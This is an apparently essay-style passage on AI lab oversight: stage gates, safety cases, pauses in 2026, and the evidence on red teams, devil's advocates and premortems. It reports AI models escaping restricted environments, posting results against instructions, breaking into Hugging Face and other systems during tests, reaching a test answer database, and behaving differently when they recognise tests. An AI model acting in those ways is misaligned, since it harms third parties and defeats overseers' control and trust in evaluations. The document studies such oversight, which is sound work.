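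The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year and eventually let all of them through. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, research plans that did not include the people affected, possible misuse, and data that did not represent the population. In a later survey of 26 researchers, all were willing to go through the review again, and 15 (58%) thought it had influenced their project's design. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 37% and 77%. Stanford later extended the review to other grant programmes, including some outside AI.

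The panel aimed to improve projects rather than reject them, so the review was not necessarily a formality, though it may look like one because every project passed. Researchers also had a strong reason to cooperate because they could not spend any money until they did. That is an advantage over the laboratory visits in the previous section, which researchers could end when they lost interest. The evidence has much the same weakness as the evidence for those visits. It consists mainly of the participants' own opinions, and Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the 15 projects did less harm as a result of the review or whether their designs would have changed anyway.

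The review also happens only once, before the research begins, which is when Collingridge's dilemma says a technology's effects are hardest to predict. An AI project can change substantially within a year, and the panel does not review it again to catch such changes.

### Why a gate at release comes too late

For an AI company, the obvious time to require a review is just before a model's public release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 normally requires it then. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and only one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

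Two events in 2026 showed what can go wrong before release. In the spring, after testing a new model that could work on a problem by itself for a very long time, OpenAI let some staff use it. The model improved on a public benchmark for training small language models. It had been told to post the result only on the company's internal messaging service, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the result on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries built on it.

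OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that earlier tests missed this kind of behaviour. The company withdrew its staff's access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. Transformer noted that OpenAI told the public about the episode at least ten weeks after it happened, and that no law required the company to withdraw the model.

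The second event was more serious. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of them, including a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, were running without their usual safeguards. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got onto the internet, compromised parts of the company's research systems and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Transformer, they reached a database that contained the answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

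Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board. Anthropic had the same problem. Later in July, it revealed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

A review at release would have come after all of this. Making it stricter would not have helped, because the damage came from the testing that such a review depends on. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try. An AI company therefore needs a review before the dangerous tests as well as one after them, and the earlier review has to rely on less evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the safety practices of AI companies, advised OpenAI that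 July to assess the risks of internal use before its staff adopted a model widely.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

By November OpenAI had something closer to this. It now requires reviews between research, internal deployment and release, and a plan to give the model wider access triggers each one.

The reviewers consider whether the combined protections are adequate for what the model can do and what it can access. After deployment, OpenAI cannot isolate the model as strictly as it does during research, so it needs better evidence of good behaviour and relies more on controls in the surrounding system. If the evidence is insufficient, the model stays at its current stage.

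OpenAI wants this evidence to take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long asked for such arguments. For an AI training run, a simplified, invented example might look like this:

1. Main claim: the model will not affect any computer outside the laboratory during training.
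2. Supporting claim: the model cannot reach the internet. Evidence: specialists spent a month trying to get out and failed.
3. Supporting claim: if the model did get out, somebody would notice quickly. Evidence: the monitors caught 98 of 100 staged escapes.
4. Supporting claim: staff could then stop it in time. Evidence: they have timed the shutdown.

A critic can challenge one step of a safety case without disputing the whole. Missing two escapes in a hundred may be acceptable if the second claim is solid, but not if a model has just escaped. A safety case also requires those who want to proceed to show that it is safe. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers instead had to prove that launching was unsafe.

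In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that full safety cases were still an aspiration. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of experience with similar aircraft, but each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied before.

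A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which weakens the evidence in a way that engineers in older industries do not face. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better under test. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice, so a reviewer could use the results to compare two models, but could not treat a score as the rate of misbehaviour to expect after deployment.

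By November OpenAI was also using software to enforce part of the review requirement. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that covers the company's research infrastructure. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The job receives an identification number, and each time it needs output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run. The output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, every job is refused.

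SPICE's gate worked because a research council could withhold permission. Control Room does not depend on anyone remembering to ask for permission, which matters in a laboratory that runs many jobs. However, it can guarantee only that somebody approved a safety case, not that the safety case was good.

### Anthropic's timetable

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic publishes its main public assessments, called risk reports, every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of two kinds than the models in earlier reports. The two risks are that a model sabotages important work entrusted to it, and that models take over AI research and speed it up dramatically. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and review any decisions since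 the last report to use these higher-risk internal models within the company.

AI can change a lot in three to six months, so the policy adds two exceptions. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already covered.

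This timetable has some advantages over a gate. A report on all the models together can reveal a risk that grows a little with each one. Separate reviews might miss such a risk, as they did with the shuttle's O-rings. The timetable also gives assessors time. Anthropic once required a full round of tests every three months and found that its staff were too busy repeating them to improve them.

But the 30 days are a deadline for an analysis, and the model may be in use throughout. They also begin only when the company has determined that the model is riskier, which may be some time after employees start using it. In the spring, OpenAI's model got out of its restricted environment in about an hour. The published analysis is therefore better suited to informing outsiders than to catching a dangerous model before it acts. Anthropic does have other controls, including a senior officer who must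 approve relevant decisions about developing and deploying models.

### What Anthropic gained and lost by giving up fixed thresholds

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, was much more like a series of gates. It defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required protections, and the company promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate ones. Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026, though the policy still names capabilities that call for stronger protections, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to meet its own full standard of safety before continuing. It now has a smaller set of plans for itself and recommends the stricter standard for the whole industry.

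Anthropic gives two reasons. First, lists of required protections proved too rigid, because nobody could specify years ahead which ones a future model would need. Second, if one careful company stopped while the rest went on, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe.

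The flexibility has been useful, because a rule written in 2023 would probably have measured the wrong thing. Anthropic has had to revise its threshold for automated research twice since February. Part of the definition is whether automation has doubled the speed of AI progress. In July the company decided that progress at a constant speed would not cross the threshold, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help. This seems sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and accelerates.

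In the same example, Anthropic lost the benefits of limits fixed in advance. A company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it can easily conclude, perhaps sincerely, that they have not reached it. Writing limits down before the first exception, suggested earlier as a remedy for normalization, also lets outsiders compare what a company did with what it promised. When the standard is a "strong argument" for safety, outsiders can only disagree about whether the argument was strong.

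Other companies can make Anthropic's argument about competition too. If each company will stop only when its rivals do, none will stop first, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised that the company would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, found no explanation of how Amodei would know that this point had come, which a threshold is supposed to make clear.

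OpenAI kept its High and Critical levels, and in August 2026 it suspected that the forthcoming Astra had reached Critical. Before reaching a final verdict, it paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. A threshold should work this way, with developers taking precautions when they are unsure whether it has been reached, although after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI might have done the same without a written rule.

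A threshold that bound every company would answer the objection about competition, but it would need a measure that works for all of them. OpenAI's leaders suggested such a threshold at the end of November 2026. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model passed a set level of capability, judged partly by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and does not capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step.

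### The halts of 2026

OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to secure and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs, and that moving this work to more secure systems caused substantial delays. While the largest planned run stayed on hold, staff did smaller ones to see how the models behaved.

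OpenAI also introduced a rule for responding to monitor alarms. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If it looks like a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a small stage gate in the middle of a training run. At its slowest, the process would take about an hour, the same time the model took to get out in the spring.

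These improvements did not prevent another escape. IT之家 reported that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a network configuration fault and used it to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. After July, it had closed many of the connections through which models could reach the internet, but had kept some for purposes such as record-keeping and identity checks. When it later set AI agents to attack these remaining services, they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

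So in August, OpenAI had resumed work before its environments were secure. It may have believed they were, but the remaining connections had not yet been examined as closely as they later were. The September halt ended with a simpler protection. The most capable models now train without live internet access and practise on a stored copy of web pages instead, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains. OpenAI intends to keep this rule until its other safeguards are good enough to justify wider access, but it has not said how good they must be.

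On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest part of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. By the company's account, the delay did not follow an accident. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

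Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. The wait gives staff a chance to find a hidden fault before it can affect the model's successors. In the same essay, he proposed a law that would make companies wait roughly five times as long, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

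The model of a race between AI teams would predict this apparent inconsistency, since only a wait that binds every company leaves their positions much as they were. It is unclear whether 14 days is long enough to find anything. The faults in OpenAI's long-running model became apparent only when people used it for real work, and staff would learn more from a wait if they spent it giving the new model difficult tasks and watching it closely than if they left it unused.

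The six-week delay to pretraining probably gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and its rivals have not stopped. The estimate depends on a model of how AI progress works, and it measures only the postponement. If Anthropic fixes a serious security weakness during those six weeks, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have without it.

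### Checking a pause from outside

People outside a company cannot easily tell whether it has paused at all, because they would see much the same delay in a model's release whether the reason was safety, marketing or a training run that had gone badly. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that, after OpenAI's August announcement, some online commenters called the company's security work a black box and asked what evidence anyone could examine apart from OpenAI's own word. Others suspected marketing, or wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a failed training run.

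The company's finances can support either view. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, which disappointed some investors, and its operating loss rose to $12.3 billion. Stopping is costly for a company in that position, which is a reason to believe it was sincere. But such a company also has more to gain from a respectable explanation for a disappointing result.

InfoCom reported that OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. A company has less reason to pause if it cannot tell whether its rivals have paused, so a promise to pause together would have little effect without a way to check it.

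The law does little to help the public with this. California requires the largest developers to send a state office an assessment of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement after the companies objected. Transformer reports that a single adviser reviews the assessments and that the state cannot compel a company to change anything in response.

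## What a red team is, and whether assigned opposition works

A stage gate protects people only if the reviewers notice the faults in the work. Premise 3 was that assigned opponents find faults that supporters miss. If that is true, an organisation can improve its reviews with a red team, whose job is to attack the work to find its faults.

### Saints, war games and Soviet bombers

In 1587 the Catholic Church gave an official called the promoter of the faith, who became known as the devil's advocate, the job of arguing against each candidate for sainthood. He might argue, for example, that a candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the role was meant to balance the views of the people deciding, who mostly favoured the candidate. The Church gave up the traditional role in 1983. When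 it considered Mother Teresa, it instead invited one of her fiercest critics, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who believed what he argued. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

The "red" in "red team" comes from military games. Prussian officers in the nineteenth century practised on maps with red and blue pieces for the two armies, and American planners in the Cold War used red for the Soviet side. In a large American exercise in 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the red force and sank 16 ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next, because thousands of troops still had training to complete. The exercise then continued much as planned, although the red team had found a serious weakness.

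Intelligence agencies have also used opposing teams. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet military strength. The organisers chose people who already thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. Team B expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. A red team can therefore be wrong even when it is sincere and well informed. Even so, according to *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security*, analysts who once associated such exercises with outlying thinkers now use them widely.

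### Looking for trouble in an insulin pump

Several other practices resemble red teaming. Suppose a company is developing a pump for people with diabetes. The pump measures blood sugar and injects insulin automatically, and too much insulin can kill. The company wants 50 volunteers to try it at home for three months.

| Practice | What happens at the company |
|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | An engineer who supports the trial argues against it at a meeting, because her manager asked her to |
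| Sincere dissent | An engineer says the trial should wait, because he believes the sensors misread in cold weather |
| Premortem | The team imagines that a volunteer has died in the third week, and everyone writes down possible causes |
| Penetration test | Security specialists spend two weeks trying to break into the pump through its wireless connection |
| Audit | An inspector checks whether the company has done the tests and kept the records that the standard for medical devices requires |
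| Red team | A group with ten pumps and a month to spare looks for any way to cause an overdose, and checks the company's calculation that overdoses will be rare |

A penetration test is a narrow kind of red teaming whose scope both sides agree on in advance. The security specialists would not notice the cold sensors, because nobody asked them to look. An auditor might pass a dangerous pump if the standard did not cover the danger. A premortem is cheap and needs no outsiders, but it can bring out only what the team already knows or can imagine. Some of the experiments below suggest that sincere dissent may be the most valuable of all, but a manager can't order it. The company can only hire people who are likely to disagree and avoid punishing them when they do.

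### Attacking the pump and attacking the argument

A red team can try to make the pump fail or look for a mistake in the argument that the pump is safe.

Suppose the company argues that the pump gives an overdose only if both of its sensors fail on the same day. Each fails on one day in 1,000, so the company calculates that both will fail together on one day in a million. That calculation is correct only if the failures are independent. A red team might discover that a tenth of each sensor's failures happen when sweat loosens the patch that holds both sensors. Both would then fail together on about one day in 10,000, and the chance of at least one overdose during the trial would be about 36% rather than under 0.5%.

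The team would probably not have found this by wearing the pumps. Ten pumps running for 30 days give 300 days of use, so a fault that appears once in 10,000 days would most likely not appear. But someone who only reads the calculation may never learn that the pump injects a second dose when its owner restarts it.

Attacking a product and checking its safety argument also produce different evidence. If the red team makes a pump give an overdose, it has proved that an overdose is possible. If the team tries and fails, the pump may be safe, or the attackers may have lacked time or skill. A mistake in the safety argument means that the company no longer has a good reason to call the pump safe, but it doesn't show that the pump is dangerous.

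### Does a devil's advocate help?

Most experiments on assigned opposition test a devil's advocate, because one critic in a meeting is easier to study than a group of specialists working for a month. In a typical experiment at a business school, small groups read about a company's problem and recommend a strategy, and judges rate the recommendations.

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to make decisions. Some groups talked until they reached consensus. In others, some members acted as devil's advocates and criticised the recommendation of the rest. The remaining groups used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also propose an alternative based on opposite assumptions. Both kinds of opposition led to better recommendations than consensus did. They also led groups to examine their assumptions better, especially with dialectical inquiry.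 But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again. A laboratory that uses a devil's advocate every week may therefore make better decisions but find that relations among its staff get worse.

The participants in that experiment were students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with rising middle managers, and opposition again beat consensus. It is less clear which kind of opposition is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result. However, the devil's advocacy groups took longer to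 produce a plan.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's uncriticized advice. He could not show the same for dialectical inquiry. Coulthart (2015) later reviewed methods for intelligence analysts in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* and also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. Coulthart concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis.

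### People who mean it

Nemeth suspected that pretending to disagree is a poor substitute for disagreeing. In her first experiment on this, each participant sat behind a partition and discussed a personal injury case by computer with three other people, but the experimenters had written the messages that seemed to come from the others. Participants had to choose the compensation for pain and suffering, and all of them favoured less than $150,000. Some participants saw everyone else agree with them, while the rest saw one person argue for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

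Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In the groups with dissent, one member was an accomplice who typed prepared comments. Afterwards, each participant suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the people who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and theirs were also more creative.

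Surprisingly, the benefit of dissent disappeared when the experimenter had asked for the objections, even when the devil's advocate believed the assigned position and everyone knew it. The words were the same as the sincere dissenter's. Nemeth suggests that people treat anyone playing a role differently because they can't persuade that person to change sides.

Something similar seems to have happened to George Ball, an American under-secretary of state who opposed escalating the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who worked in the White House, recalled in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that officials encouraged Ball to become their in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, felt they had given his view a full hearing, and kept escalating the war. Thomson opposed the war himself, and Ball might have lost the argument anyway.

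Nemeth's result has support beyond studies using students or computers. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, and in others some members disagreed. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already want to do. Real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did, partly by affecting how confident the groups were.

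Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three repeatedly allocate money between two options. People often put more money into a losing option to justify what they have already spent. The groups that did this less were those with both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gave the person who disagreed permission to keep talking.

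These experiments don't necessarily contradict Schwenk, because they tested a different question. Nemeth kept the arguments identical to isolate the effect of sincerity. In the business school experiments, the critics had to think of objections, so the groups with critics also had more arguments to consider. It is plausible that new arguments help, but help less when the group knows the critic is acting.

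If so, the result is less worrying for a red team than for a devil's advocate. A red team that makes the insulin pump give an overdose doesn't need to persuade anyone that it is sincere, because the engineers can watch it happen. Sincerity matters more when the red team has only an argument, particularly one that depends on judgement.

### The premortem and its 30%

The psychologist Gary Klein recommended the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down possible reasons, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all are recorded, and the manager uses the list to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns.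 During the premortem, one member said the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field, and it then emerged that the developers had built a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many descriptions of premortems repeat the figure, which comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the paper does not support the word "correctly". People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but Mitchell and her colleagues did not judge whether the reasons were any good.

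Later studies measured people's confidence in a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested improvements, the premortem group regained the most confidence. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop among 53 students who considered a plan to make everyone at a university change their email password within five days. Imagining that the plan had succeeded did not have this effect. In a second experiment with 43 students, there was no clear difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group.

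Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident to begin with. No one carried out the plan in either experiment, so we can't know whether the students' doubts were justified.

A trial by Gallop, reported in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, is more relevant to a laboratory. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Each team used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming, and experts who did not know which method a team had used scored its list. The premortem teams found more risks that were both plausible and original. The organisers had based the task on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying the damaging surprises that project had missed.

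There is also some evidence about performance. In *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), 52 army cadets planned and carried out six short field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with the army's usual method. The teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach after a premortem.

The largest recent trials are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made people less confident, as before. But they mostly blamed the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely than people who hadn't done a premortem to do anything to improve their results. A research team might similarly conclude from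 a premortem that a careless user or a hostile journalist will ruin its project, and leave the design unchanged. However, these participants worked alone, and Klein designed the method for teams in which members can say what others have left out.

### From short experiments to laboratories

Some of these studies included managers, cadets or engineers, so the results are less likely to apply only to students. The short tasks are a greater problem, because no participant had spent ten years working on the torpedo or expected to win a prize for it. The motivated reasoning described earlier should be stronger in a real laboratory, which makes opposition more necessary but also harder to accept. Participants in an experiment also hear the criticism only once, whereas a critic in a laboratory may object every month, and colleagues may learn to ignore the objections or prepare for them.

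Real red teams also have advantages over the people in these experiments. They can build tools, study a system for months and choose members with the right expertise. An hour-long experiment could easily miss most of the benefit.

Evidence from organisations that use these methods is thin. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, looked back on almost eight years of premortems. It reported that teams had identified up to 60 risks in about half a day, far more efficiently than with other techniques. But the people who judged the method also used it and liked it, and a long list may contain many trivial risks.

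A 2004 law directed American intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, of which devil's advocacy is one of the best known. The agencies should therefore be able to provide better evidence, but *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used them. Time pressure did not seem to be the reason, but analysts with training were more likely to use the techniques. A company that creates a red team may therefore also have to teach people how to work with it.

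### Calogero's two teams

A red team assessing whether a particle collider will destroy the Earth could attack only the argument that the collider is safe, because nobody can test the danger by trying to cause it.

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some physicists wondered whether it could create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), this disaster would require that strangelets exist, are reasonably stable and carry a negative charge, and that the collider can make them. Most physicists thought this combination very unlikely, but if it happened, the whole planet might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

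Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, calculated that the risk was below two in a billion for each year of operation. They based this on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider provides. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up in newly forming stars and made them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

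The physicist Francesco Calogero thought the safety reports read as if they were meant to calm people down. He had been secretary general of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with the dangers of nuclear weapons. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he accused the experts of bias and of worrying too much about how their words would affect public relations. *The Black Hole Case* adds that the CERN physicists had a stake in the outcome, because their own laboratory was planning similar experiments.

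In 2000 Calogero proposed two teams. A blue team would try to assess the risk objectively, and a red team would act as devil's advocates and try to show that the experiment was dangerous. The teams would then criticise each other's work and revise their calculations over several rounds. Brookhaven and CERN instead relied on panels of physicists who assessed the danger together.

The repeated exchange is important because a red team ordered to find a danger will probably write an alarming report even about a safe machine, as Team B did about Soviet bombers. The blue team needs a chance to answer, and the final estimate should not come from the red team alone. The exchange also reduces the problem Nemeth identified, because a physicist can check a calculation without caring whether its author believes the conclusion.

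A red team might not have found every mistake. In 2005 the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument from cosmic rays. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, anyone alive to study the question would be on one of the few planets that had escaped, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years on the flawed argument. A red team made up only of nuclear physicists could well have missed the flaw too, because it concerned what observers can infer from their own survival.

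Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment should go ahead. Without such a threshold, two teams could agree on the odds of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to run the experiment.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports. Such a number can be correct only if the reasoning behind it is. The formula that an earlier section applied to the ignition of the atmosphere takes this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

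P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The term P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is all that a safety report can provide. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion. The figures used for the atmosphere, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if there is one, then give:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

The total is again about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times what the report says.

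These figures are only an illustration, but the chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal examined its papers as closely as the leading ones do. The CERN argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of containing at least one.

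The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. In their own example, Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, which lowers the total to about one in a million. A sceptic could choose a far smaller number, because a mistake in a proof that strangelets are harmless does not create a strangelet. After Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument from cosmic rays, the danger still looked negligible. The formula can't supply this probability, but people who use it have to state their assumptions.

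Ord and colleagues also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described ways it might cause a disaster.

### What a red team can change

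If a red team searches an argument and finds nothing, a flaw is less likely, but how much less depends on what share of flaws the team normally catches. Experts can miss most flaws. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* sent reviewers a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses, and the reviewers found an average of two. An organisation could test its own red team the same way, by planting mistakes in a safety case and counting how many the team reports.

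The table shows how different results would change the initial risk of 1 in 100,000 if the red team raised no false alarms.

| Result | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No red team | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A team that catches 25% of flaws finds none | 1 in 1,333 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 133,000 |
| A team that catches 90% of flaws finds none | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
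| The team finds a flaw that nobody has repaired | Certain | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The team's work leads to an independent backup | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A mediocre red team that finds nothing hardly reduces the risk, although its clean report may make everyone feel much safer. If it finds a flaw, the estimated risk rises a thousandfold until someone repairs or replaces the safety argument. Such a finding would be a good reason to stop at a stage gate.

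The backup in the last row reduces the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. For the insulin pump, it could be a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose. For a collider, it could be a second argument that does not depend on the first. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach to address the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They first argued that the black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth is still here. If that was wrong too, a black hole that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A red team would have to refute all three arguments to revive the fear.

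A red team can also challenge the report's own figure, P(X|A), by finding a better measurement or a wrong input. In this example that would be almost pointless, because reducing one in a billion to zero would lower the total risk by about a hundredth of one per cent. It would matter much more for a pump whose makers expected one volunteer in 100 to have an overdose, because that stated risk is far larger than the extra risk from a flawed argument. The red team would then do better to spend its month attacking the pump rather than the argument.

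## Internal red teams in AI companies

Red teams in AI companies, like the red team for the insulin pump, can attack either a product or the argument that it is safe. Most attack a model or the product built around it. Far fewer attack the company's argument that the model is safe enough to use. The best documented team of this second kind works at Anthropic.

### Attacking the product

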